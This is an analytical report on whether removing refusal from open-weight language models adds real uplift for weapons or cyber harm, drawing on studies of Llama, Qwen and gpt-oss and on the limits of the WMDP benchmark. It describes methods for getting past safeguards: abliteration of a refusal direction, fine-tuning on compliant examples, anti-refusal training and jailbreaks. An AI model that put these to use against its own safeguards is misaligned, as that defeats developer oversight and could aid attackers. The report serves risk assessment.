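# Whether removing refusal from a language model adds real harmful uplift

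## Refusal, its removal and what counts as uplift

A large language model produces text by predicting one fragment at a time. It gains most of its knowledge in a first stage of training, on an enormous body of text. In a later, much shorter stage, developers train it to follow instructions as an assistant and to decline certain requests, such as how to make a weapon or break into a company's network. Refusal is this trained tendency to decline requests that the model classifies as harmful.

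Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish its weights, the numerical parameters that hold what the model has learned, so anyone can download the model, run it privately, alter it and share copies. Many people alter these models to remove refusal. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

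People disagree about how much harm removing refusal adds. An altered model will answer questions that the original declines, but the answers may be wrong, available through a ten-minute web search, or already provided by another free model. The dispute is about uplift, meaning the increase in what a person can achieve with a model over what they could achieve with a stated alternative. Much of the confusion comes from not stating the alternative.

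### What refusal training changes

Developers at first taught refusal as a yes-or-no decision. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's models learned either to comply in full or to decline outright, depending on the intent a prompt seemed to reveal. It illustrates the weakness of this approach with two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 model for exactly the same technical information. o3 had the knowledge to answer both, but it answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the one whose wording hinted at harm.

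Willingness is whether a model attempts a harmful request, and researchers measure it by the compliance rate. Capability is whether the attempt would be correct and useful. Removing refusal can matter because refusal training mainly affects willingness and leaves most of the capability in place.

With GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a training reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so an answer that clearly violates the safety policy gets zero reward however helpful it is. A model trained this way often explains a sensitive subject in general terms but withholds the operational detail. This complicates measurement, because a grader who looks only for an outright "no" will count such an answer as compliance, although a malicious user gets little from it.

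### How people remove it

A refusal-removed model is one that someone has altered, by any method, so that it seldom or never refuses. Its parent is the original released model, with its refusal training intact.

One way to remove refusal is to train the model further on examples of compliance. Few examples are needed, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The document adds that further training on harmless data can also weaken refusal by accident.

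The other route edits the weights directly, without further training. It originated with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In each model, the researchers found one direction in this space that accompanied refusal. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They then made the erasure permanent with a small edit to the weights, and reported "minimal effect on other capabilities". The practice later became known as abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

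Later work complicates this picture. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. It traces the overlap between them to a shared core, with further features specific to each category. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied three training methods to three models of eight or nine billion parameters and found that the method changed how the model computed refusal internally. The same edit may therefore affect different models differently.

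Models also decline some questions because they lack the knowledge, and these refusals resemble safety refusals inside the model as well as in wording. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 213 matched sets of prompts. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the directions for the two kinds of refusal reached a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. A simple classifier trained on safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals 80 to 86% of the time, while one trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals only 58 to 63% of the time. If the two kinds share this much of their mechanism, an edit meant to remove safety refusals could also weaken knowledge refusals. The altered model would then answer more questions about which it knows nothing,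 and its error rate would rise without any loss of knowledge. This is a conjecture from the geometry, but it is a reason not to take a large rise in compliance as evidence that the model has become much more dangerous.

Abliteration cannot teach a model anything new, but further training can. Training a model on specialised texts may make it more capable as well as less likely to refuse, in which case a test of the resulting model measures both effects together.

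### Jailbreaks, helpful-only models and filters

People often use "uncensored" without distinguishing jailbroken models from models whose refusal has been removed. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an unaltered model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, so the user has to find wording that works. Such prompts are plentiful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one project that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Still, many current models resist older jailbreaks, and a company that hosts its own model can respond to new ones. A model whose refusal has been removed complies without a jailbreak, and the original model's developer cannot repair it.

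A helpful-only model is a version that a developer trains to comply with all requests, usually for internal testing. It behaves similarly to a refusal-removed model, but its developer has access to the original training data and methods, and normally does not release it to the public.

System-level safeguards are the filters and monitoring that a provider places around a model, separate from the model's own refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group FAR.AI, sorts protections into four kinds. A developer can keep dangerous capabilities out of the model, train it to refuse, put controls such as filters around it, or restrict who may use it. Publishing the weights gives up the last two, because whoever runs the model then decides which controls to put around it and who may use it. The developer also cannot withdraw the model after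 publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI was able to withdraw a faulty 2025 update to GPT-4o because it hosted the model, but could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released that year with more than three million downloads a month.

For an open-weight model that learned hazardous material, refusal is the only one of the four protections left, and users can remove it. Preventing the model from learning the material is a more durable protection. Tse and colleagues observe that a downstream user cannot reactivate something the model never learned, though the user can still give the model dangerous documents to work from.

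### Willingness times capability

The relation between the two properties fits on one line:

P(useful answer) = P(comply) × P(correct, given compliance)

A refusal yields no useful answer, so the equation is exact, provided that both factors refer to the same set of requests and that "correct" means correct and useful for the purpose. Removing refusal raises the first factor. If the second is close to zero, the product stays close to zero, because the model complies more often but is still rarely correct. If the first factor was already high, removing refusal can add little. For a parent model that already complies with 90% of requests, perfect compliance can raise the product by at most a ninth, as long as accuracy stays the same.

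Measuring the product directly would require a set of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such set and point out that publishing one could be a security risk. They instead estimate the product by multiplying the compliance rate on open-ended harmful questions by accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge thought to correlate with hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber skill. This is practical, but the identity no longer holds because the two factors come from different questions. The estimate also assumes that a model which picks the right option out of four can write sound instructions. And because random guessing gives 25% accuracy, a model that never refuses and has no relevant knowledge would still score 0.25. The estimate is therefore better for comparing versions of a model than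 for stating anyone's chance of getting real help.

Even on a single set of requests, the second factor, accuracy, is hard to compare between the two models. The parent's accuracy covers only the requests it was willing to answer, which may be the mildest, while the altered model's covers nearly all of them. Lower accuracy in the altered model could therefore mean that the edit damaged it, or just that it answered harder questions. A low score could also mean either that the model lacks the capability or that elicitation failed. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools or further training to make a model show its full capability in a test.

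### Gain over what?

The measured uplift can depend heavily on which alternative the model is compared with. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model and someone removes its refusal, but a rival free model was already available.

| Model (all figures invented) | Complies | Correct when it complies | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 5% | 60% | 0.030 |
| Refusal-removed version | 95% | 58% | 0.551 |
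| Rival free model | 90% | 60% | 0.540 |

The altered version gains 0.521 over its parent. Greater willingness to answer accounts for all of that gain, which would have been 0.540 if a slight loss of accuracy had not reduced it by 0.019. The altered version gains 0.011 over the rival. It gives about 18 times as many useful answers as its parent and 1.02 times as many as the rival, so accurate figures from the same table can make the uplift look alarming or reassuring, depending on the baseline.

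If the parent and the altered version are instead right only 2% of the time, the same jump in compliance raises the share of useful answers from 0.001 to 0.019. The altered model is still nearly useless, even though it gives useful answers 19 times as often as the parent.

Comparing the modified model with its parent measures how much protection refusal provided. Dombrowski and colleagues call this difference the "safety gap". Developers need to know it, since it shows whether the released model was safe only because it refused harmful requests. It does not measure what the public gained from the modified model, because people already had other options.

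Comparing the altered model with other available models comes closer to that. Policy documents call the result marginal risk. Tse and colleagues accept that an open model adds minimal net risk where it merely replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, but they concede that most evaluations still don't systematically measure models against such baselines. A serious objection to relying on this comparison alone is that the baseline rises as new models are released. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which each release adds a little risk to the one before and the total becomes unacceptable. In the invented figures, twenty successive releases that each added 0.011 would add 0.22 in total, though each increase would be judged negligible. The report's remedy is to set a tolerable level of total risk first and compare against that.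 The type of model used as the baseline also matters, because a hosted model that has filters and can be withdrawn by its provider is a weaker alternative than a downloaded one.

Web search does not fit into the table because a search engine has no compliance rate. What it yields depends on the searcher's skill and patience, so this comparison needs people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model by itself, and people with the model. It measures uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it, so a value of 1 means no uplift. If people cannot do the task without the model, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign that the model has created a new capability. This sign is crude, because a single lucky success with the model would make the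 ratio infinite, just as a hundred successes would. The paper also complains, fairly, that reports from red teams, the testers who try to provoke harmful output, rarely include a web-search baseline and so cannot show what the model added.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes how developers might argue that their safeguards suffice. The developer estimates the existing risk without the AI assistant, then the risk with an assistant that has no safeguards, and lowers the second estimate according to how well the safeguards hold up. Uplift is this lowered estimate minus the existing risk. For open-weight models, the reduction for safeguards mostly disappears, because a determined user can obtain a version without them.

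### From a correct answer to a completed act

All of this concerns a model's answers, and more is needed for an answer to lead to a harmful event. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this gap as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is what that actor can bring: expertise, money, materials, equipment, access and other people. A model can add rungs to the ladder, for example by explaining uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply centrifuges.

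A project that takes many steps is also harder to complete with an unreliable model. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a project needs ten correct answers in a row and that the refusal-removed model above is right 58% of the time on each, independently. The chance of ten correct answers is 0.58 to the tenth power, about 0.4%. The odds are better in real projects because people can check, retry and ask again, provided that they can recognize a wrong answer. A novice often cannot, and in a laboratory the error may show only after weeks of work. CSIS compares a gain in writing biological protocols with a laboratory trial, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect on completing the work itself. The gap between getting instructions and completing the work is smaller for computer attacks, because the whole operation happens online and a model with the right tools can run its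 own code, detect failures and try something else.

Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They note that a professional team can remove refusal from a model once and republish it, so others don't need the skill to alter it themselves. But the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to lie mostly with well-resourced actors.

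## Hazardous-knowledge scores before and after removal in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5

Dombrowski and colleagues applied their estimate, accuracy times compliance, to two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). They tested each original model, removed its refusal and tested it again. The results are fairly good evidence on the narrow question of whether a model knows less after its refusal is removed, but much weaker evidence on whether the altered model could help anyone build a weapon.

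### What WMDP asks

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Later evaluations mostly use a slightly smaller version, with 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions.

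The benchmark had to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing it, so its questions cover material between ordinary science and actual weapon instructions. This material is a precursor, close neighbour or component of the dangerous knowledge. A biology question may concern a specialised laboratory technique, and a cyber question may ask what a piece of code does. Some of the material is quite ordinary, and nearly a third of the chemistry questions (130 of 412) are classed as general knowledge.

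Experts also flagged questions that seemed too sensitive to release, and the team kept 122 of them, all on biology, as a private test. Two open models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after "unlearning", a form of training meant to erase selected knowledge. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive ones. But the private questions are also multiple-choice, so the comparison does not show whether scores on either set reflect practical skill.

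Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They add that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

Models rarely refuse these questions, which are worded like exam questions and state no intent to harm anyone. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assessed a coding model and three other open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the other models refused none.

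Dombrowski and colleagues used likelihood scoring as a further precaution. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible first fragment of its reply. The scorer compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D and records the most probable letter as the answer. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to a word that opens a refusal, 4% to B and 1% to each of the other letters. The model would most likely refuse if it wrote freely, but the scorer records B.

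This makes the accuracy score almost independent of willingness, as the researchers intended. If WMDP accuracy is unchanged after refusal is removed, the alteration has not damaged the model's recall of facts. But the score would be the same whether the original model refused every dangerous request or none, so it can't measure what a user gains from the removal.

### A separate test of compliance

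To measure willingness, the researchers needed requests that a safety-trained model would normally decline. Existing collections concentrate on ordinary crime, so they built their own. They used a language model to generate topics and then open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, and discarded the questions that an automated classifier rated safe. This left 283 biology, 312 chemistry and 516 cyber requests. They gave these to each tested model and used StrongREJECT, a language model that judges harmful answers, to classify each reply as compliance or refusal.

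The set has no answer key, so a fluent but false reply counts as compliance, just like a correct one. The paper also doesn't describe any expert review of the requests, so it's unclear how many would matter to a real attacker.

The full paper, which is more detailed, presents the biology requests as newly generated, so the two factors cannot be assumed to cover much the same knowledge. FAR.AI's shorter account, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), instead describes the requests as WMDP questions that a classifier rated dangerous and the team reworded in open-ended form. If that were right, the knowledge covered would largely overlap.

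### Accuracy stays, compliance jumps

The researchers removed refusal by abliteration and, separately, by fine-tuning (further training) on a few dozen harmful requests paired with compliant replies. The table gives their biology results as percentages.

| Parent model | Accuracy: parent | Accuracy: abliterated | Accuracy: fine-tuned | Complies: parent | Complies: abliterated | Complies: fine-tuned |
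|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57 | 56 | 57 | 2 | 67 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66 | 66 | 67 | 3 | 85 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 74 | 73 | 0 | 98 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83 | 82 | 82 | 39 | 100 | 81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 82 | 82 | 18 | 99 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85 | – | 85 | 3 | – | 80 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51 | – | 45 | 74 | – | 51 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67 | 65 | 67 | 75 | 92 | 79 |
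| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75 | 74 | 75 | 43 | 99 | 98 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81 | 81 | 82 | 20 | 100 | 95 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84 | 84 | 84 | 21 | 98 | 92 |

Accuracy rises with model size, from a little over 55% in the smallest Llama to 85% in the largest, and removing refusal by abliteration hardly changes it. Qwen 0.5B lost six points, but no other model's score changed by more than two. The margin of error on this many questions is about two points, judging by the intervals in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. Chemistry and cyber accuracy also stayed within two points of the parent model's in every case.

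In the paper's tables, every abliterated model with seven billion or more parameters complied with at least 98% of the biology requests, which is higher than the "up to 95%" given in the text for altered models. The text also says that original models typically comply with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, but in the tables this is true of only four of the six original Llama models and none of the original Qwen models, which complied with 20 to 75%.

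The researchers discuss Llama 3.3 70B, at 18%, as an exception and note that earlier work also found it unusually compliant. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 39%. The researchers included its results in the tables but left it out of the charts because its points overlapped with those of Llama 3.3 70B.

The team also simulated a well-meaning developer removing refusal by accident, by training models on 1,000 examples whose replies were all safe, many of them explicit refusals. Llama 3.1 8B still went from complying with none of the biology requests to complying with 86%, while the 1B model reached only 26%. The training also lowered some knowledge scores, with Qwen 72B's cyber accuracy falling from 63% to 54%. The extra training probably caused this drop rather than the loss of refusal, since abliteration had no such effect.

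The researchers also checked for damage that WMDP accuracy would miss. They had each model answer 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku, another language model, rate the answers. They put the typical loss from fine-tuning at 10 to 30 percentage points, with larger models losing less. In their tables, the Llama models trained on harmful requests lost 5 to 23 points, with the smallest loss at 405B. The abliterated Llama models stayed within two points of the original models, and among the abliterated Qwen models, only the 1.5B lost more than one point.

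Part of the loss from fine-tuning may come from the style of the training examples. The samples printed in the paper agree to help and then ask the user for more details, which doesn't answer a trivia question well. A different training set might do less harm. The test is also easy, and so small that each question is worth a full point. Short trivia answers would not reveal a weakened ability to plan or to correct a mistake. Other evidence on damage from removal uses harder tasks.

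The team did not obtain a good-quality abliterated version of Llama 405B, the largest model in the study, so the findings on abliterating Llama only cover models of up to 70 billion parameters. Llama 405B was too big for the team's usual procedure on eight high-end processors, so they fine-tuned it in a compressed form with a separate setup. Abliteration also failed on Qwen 0.5B, because the method found no direction whose removal would stop refusals and leave harmless answers unchanged.

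### Does the gap widen with size?

The study's main claim is that the safety gap grows as models get larger. Each gap below is the product of a version's rounded biology scores minus the same product for its parent model. These gaps are calculated from the published scores, as the paper shows its own products only as charts.

| Parent model | Parent's product | Gap after abliteration | Gap after fine-tuning |
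|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | – | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.38 | – | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

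The gap widens between small and large models, but not steadily. Among abliterated Llama models, it peaks at 8B and is smaller in both 70B models, because the original 70B models already complied with a fair number of requests. After fine-tuning, it dips at 70B and is highest at 405B. In Qwen, it levels off at 32B.

A wider gap also doesn't necessarily mean that the altered model is more dangerous, because the gap grows whenever the parent refuses more. From Qwen 1.5B to Qwen 72B, the abliterated model's product rose by about 0.23, from 0.60 to 0.82, while the parent's fell by 0.33. More than half of the widening therefore came from the larger parent's better refusals. The parent's refusals also affected the result for Qwen 0.5B, which refused so little to begin with that fine-tuning made it less accurate and less compliant, so its gap is negative.

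It is better supported that the abliterated models themselves score higher as they get larger. The product of compliance and accuracy for abliterated Llama models rises from 0.38 at 1B to 0.73 at 8B and 0.81 in Llama 3.3 70B. Much of the early rise comes from compliance, which increased by nearly half between 1B and 8B, while accuracy increased by about a third. The increase reflects knowledge alone only beyond 8B, where compliance has reached its ceiling.

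Dombrowski and colleagues note that two families are too few to establish a general pattern, and that these models had fairly simple safeguards. The results therefore do not show how large the gap would be in a model built to resist tampering. Later sections discuss one way to build such a model, which is to train it without hazardous biology texts.

### How far to trust accuracy times compliance

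The credit that the estimator gives for guessing distorts comparisons between models. At 95% compliance, accuracies of 55% and 85% give products of 0.52 and 0.81. Assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options, the share of questions it knows is

share known = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

which turns 55% into 40% and 85% into 80%. The products become 0.38 and 0.76. This correction is arithmetic added to the study's approximate scores, not a step that its authors took. It lowers the estimate for the small model far more than for the large one, so the larger model now scores twice as high, where before it scored about one and a half times as high.

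The true floor is probably higher than 25%. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions, and that options such as "All of the above" are usually right. Someone who knew no biology could score 42% by always picking the longest option. With 42% as the floor, the two products drop to 0.21 and 0.70.

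Models exploit such clues. In the same study, a small Google model answered 172 biology questions correctly in every ordering of the options. When the researchers deleted the question text, it still answered 39 of those correctly in every ordering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained without hazardous texts, found that all three of its test models answered 405 questions, about 32% of the biology set, correctly from the options alone, and it kept the other 868 as a more robust subset. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found a similar weakness in the cyber questions, where the length or wording of an option sometimes reveals the answer.

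Guessing can make up most of a weak model's score. The abliterated Llama 1B answers 36% of the cyber questions correctly and complies with 71% of cyber requests, and multiplying the two gives a score of 0.26. The usual correction for the 25% accuracy expected from guessing lowers that score to 0.10.

The larger problem is that the accuracy comes from exam questions and not from the dangerous requests, which correcting for guessing doesn't fix. If the abliterated Llama 8B were right on 20% of the dangerous requests (an invented figure) instead of 74%, its product would be 0.20 instead of 0.73. The authors acknowledge that their measure may overestimate dangerous capability if models are worse at the dangerous questions, which seems likely for any request that calls for a long, exact procedure. But some of the generated requests may be easier than the exam questions, and without an answer key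 nobody can tell whether the measure is too high or too low overall.

The abliterated 8B Llama scores 0.73 and the fine-tuned 405B Llama scores 0.68, so the estimator ranks a model with one-fiftieth of the parameters as the more dangerous of the two. After the 25% correction they tie at 0.64, but few people who wanted help with a difficult technical project would be indifferent between them. The smaller model scores as high because it complies more often, and the estimator counts a refused question as a permanent loss. A real user could rephrase the request or try again.

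The measured gain also depends on the baseline. The unaltered Qwen 1.5B complied with 75% of the biology requests and has a product of 0.50. Abliterated Llama 8B scores 0.73 higher than its own parent but only about 0.22 higher than the unaltered Qwen, which is also free. Both differences are subject to all the estimator's faults, and Qwen 1.5B is so small that its answers would probably not be very useful. Still, the comparison shows that some parent models in the study had little refusal to remove.

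These objections don't affect the study's conclusion that a developer who tests only the released version of a model learns very little about the versions other people could make from it. That conclusion doesn't depend on the multiplication. Llama 405B complied with 3% of the biology requests, but it could answer 85% of the exam questions, and a short round of training raised its compliance to 80%. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

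### WMDP as a measure of hazard in 2025 and 2026

WMDP has become less useful as models have improved. By June 2025, most frontier models scored near the top of its range. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) called WMDP largely saturated, meaning that scores are so high that the test no longer distinguishes between strong models.

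Models of very different ability score within a few points of each other in biology. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B had already reached 85% and 84%. Amazon's larger commercial model scored 84% in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b and 86.4% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Test procedures differ, so a one-point difference means little. Chemistry scores are lower and have more room to rise, ranging from 65 to 77% across the four models in the *Preparedness Report*.

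High scores also do not imply practical expertise. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* puts the human expert baseline on WMDP at 60%. The three-billion-parameter Llama, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, scored 66% on the biology part, but it is unlikely to be more useful in a laboratory than an expert. The benchmark probably rewards broad recall, at which language models are much better than individual specialists. AI Frontiers also notes that WMDP concentrates on theory, which leaves its practical relevance open to question.

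Ho and Berg compare many of the WMDP questions to a science quiz. They prefer the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to find the fault in a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. Its questions rely on experience that people seldom write down, and are designed so that a web search would not turn up the answers. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A good score on the Virology Capabilities Test is stronger evidence of useful help than a good score on WMDP, though Ho and Berg remain sceptical of inferring uplift from any test of this format. Neither test measures physical skill or access to equipment.

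Developers still report WMDP, largely because it is public, inexpensive to run and easy to compare across models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses all 408 chemistry questions with likelihood scoring, much as Dombrowski and colleagues did. It states that the benchmark does not assess whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or could use its knowledge in a multi-step task. Reporting the score with this caveat is sensible. Capable models now normally score high, but a low score would still be informative, for instance as a check that a model trained without hazardous texts lacks the material.

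Newer biology tests go beyond multiple choice. In a December 2025 talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025), Bryce Cai of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio described tasks in which a model with tools writes working scripts or laboratory protocols, some of which his team tried out in a laboratory. He reported that models could match the median human expert on these tasks, but he limited the claim to models "that don't refuse". Likelihood scoring cannot bypass refusal in such a test, because the model has to produce the work itself. A parent model that declines the task gets a low score regardless of its capability, so testers who want to measure that capability need a version that will attempt the task.

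## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss with refusal removed and with extra training

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained one version to stop refusing and gave two others further training, one in biology and one in computer attacks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares these versions with the released model, which helps to separate the effect of a more willing model from that of a more capable one. Refusal substantially lowered the released model's score on only one of the study's four main biology tests and on none of its cyber tests.

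### The simulated attacker

gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single high-end processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The study used a nearly finished copy of the model and the model card used the final one, so a few rankings differ between the two documents.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed the attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The budget is still generous, because OpenAI put the original training run at 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed two dollars an hour. To simulate the attack, the team also used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which outsiders do not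 have. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success.

OpenAI removed refusal by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This agrees with what Dombrowski and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen, though OpenAI used a different method and a newer model that reasons at length before it answers.

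OpenAI gave the biology version the same anti-refusal training, practice in searching the web, and training on specialist material, including published question sets and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. WMDP's biology and chemistry questions were part of that material, so WMDP was no longer a fair test of this version.

If S is a version's score on a given test, the total gain splits into two parts:

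S(biology) − S(released) = [S(anti-refusal) − S(released)] + [S(biology) − S(anti-refusal)]

The first bracket is the gain from the model's willingness to answer, if the anti-refusal training left capability unchanged, as the GPQA result suggests. The second is the combined gain from browsing and biology training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology version's improvement to anti-refusal training and browsing rather than to the specialist biology material.

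### The biology tests

The released model's refusal rate varied across the study's four main biology tests, as did the biology version's performance compared with human experts and with o3, OpenAI's stronger closed model.

| Test | Released model refuses? | Expert baseline | Biology version against experts | Biology version against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Always | About 20% | Above | Below |
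| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Seldom | 63% (strong individual), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | One point above |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Never | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Seldom | 36.4% (strong individual) | Below | Below |

The questions in Gryphon Free Response require long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific helped write the questions and marking guides, and a language model marked the answers. The released model scored about 0% because it always refused, so the first bracket covers the anti-refusal version's entire score. The version that also had biology training scored above the experts' 20%. OpenAI judged that all its helpful-only versions of gpt-oss could assemble relevant information on every stage.

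That is a large gain over the parent model. But the biology version's score was within the margin of error of all three rival open models in the study: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The team did not remove refusal from these rivals, but got past it with jailbreak prompts and by sampling several replies. Someone with some patience could therefore have obtained comparable answers from another free model. The altered gpt-oss saved that person the trouble of finding a jailbreak, which is some benefit, but much less than the rise from zero suggests.

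The Tacit Knowledge test is multiple-choice and covers facts that people normally learn from colleagues or from their own failed experiments. All the models beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none reached 80%, the score experts got as a group when their most common answer to each question was counted. The biology version did about as well as Kimi K2. The team also had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the score further.

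ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions. Each gives a published laboratory protocol that contains a serious error, describes the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience set the human baseline. OpenAI checked that gpt-oss never refused these questions, so there were no withheld answers for removing refusal to recover. Even after training on protocols with planted errors, the biology version scored below the median scientist's 42%, though slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528.

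Published protocols may appear in a model's training data, so for TroubleshootingBench OpenAI asked scientists to write down 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. The scientists also described what would happen if someone carried out a step badly. Twelve experts answered one question per protocol, and every model scored below the experts' 80th percentile. Each of the 52 questions is worth almost two points, so small differences in score mean little, but both the released and the biology version of gpt-oss beat the rival open models by a statistically significant margin.

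The four tests suggest that refusal blocked the model from collecting and explaining information, which it did well. With refusal removed, the model still showed no expert-level ability to debug laboratory work, so refusal had not been masking one. For a novice, that weakness probably matters more than the quality of a written overview.

The protocol tests, however, are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. A parent model may help with an ordinary protocol but refuse to help with an openly hazardous one, and removing refusal would then add whatever troubleshooting ability the model has. The finding that removing refusal adds almost nothing on these tests therefore applies to attackers who can disguise the purpose of each question, and other attackers would gain more.

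The released model was also less strict outside biology than its score of zero on Gryphon might suggest. In OpenAI's harder safety test, which imitates long conversations with real users, it gave unsafe replies in about 31% of non-violent crime cases and 18% of violent crime cases. Both figures were zero on a simpler set of direct requests. For ordinary crime, the released model therefore already provided part of what removing refusal offers.

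### SecureBio's tests and the comparison with o3

SecureBio worked with OpenAI on four more sets of questions, covering work with particular pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and rare specialist expertise. Wallace and colleagues report that the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The virology set had only 101 questions because the team left out those that needed images, which gpt-oss cannot read.

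SecureBio also ran longer design tasks, tasks in which the model used tools, and manual red-teaming. OpenAI reports that the altered gpt-oss was below o3 in reliability and depth over the whole assessment. The two models were evidently not equally useful, even though their average scores on question sets were similar.

For its own biology tests, the team used a helpful-only o3, so refusals could not lower the score. This version represented what an attacker might get from a hosted model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. It works as a measure of capability but less well as a baseline for uplift, because the public had only the ordinary o3 on OpenAI's servers. An open model weaker than o3 could still give people something they did not have.

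The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had placed o3 below "High" biological capability on its own risk scale. OpenAI rates a model High if the model could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in creating known biological threats. If gpt-oss stayed below o3 even after hostile training, it should be below High too.

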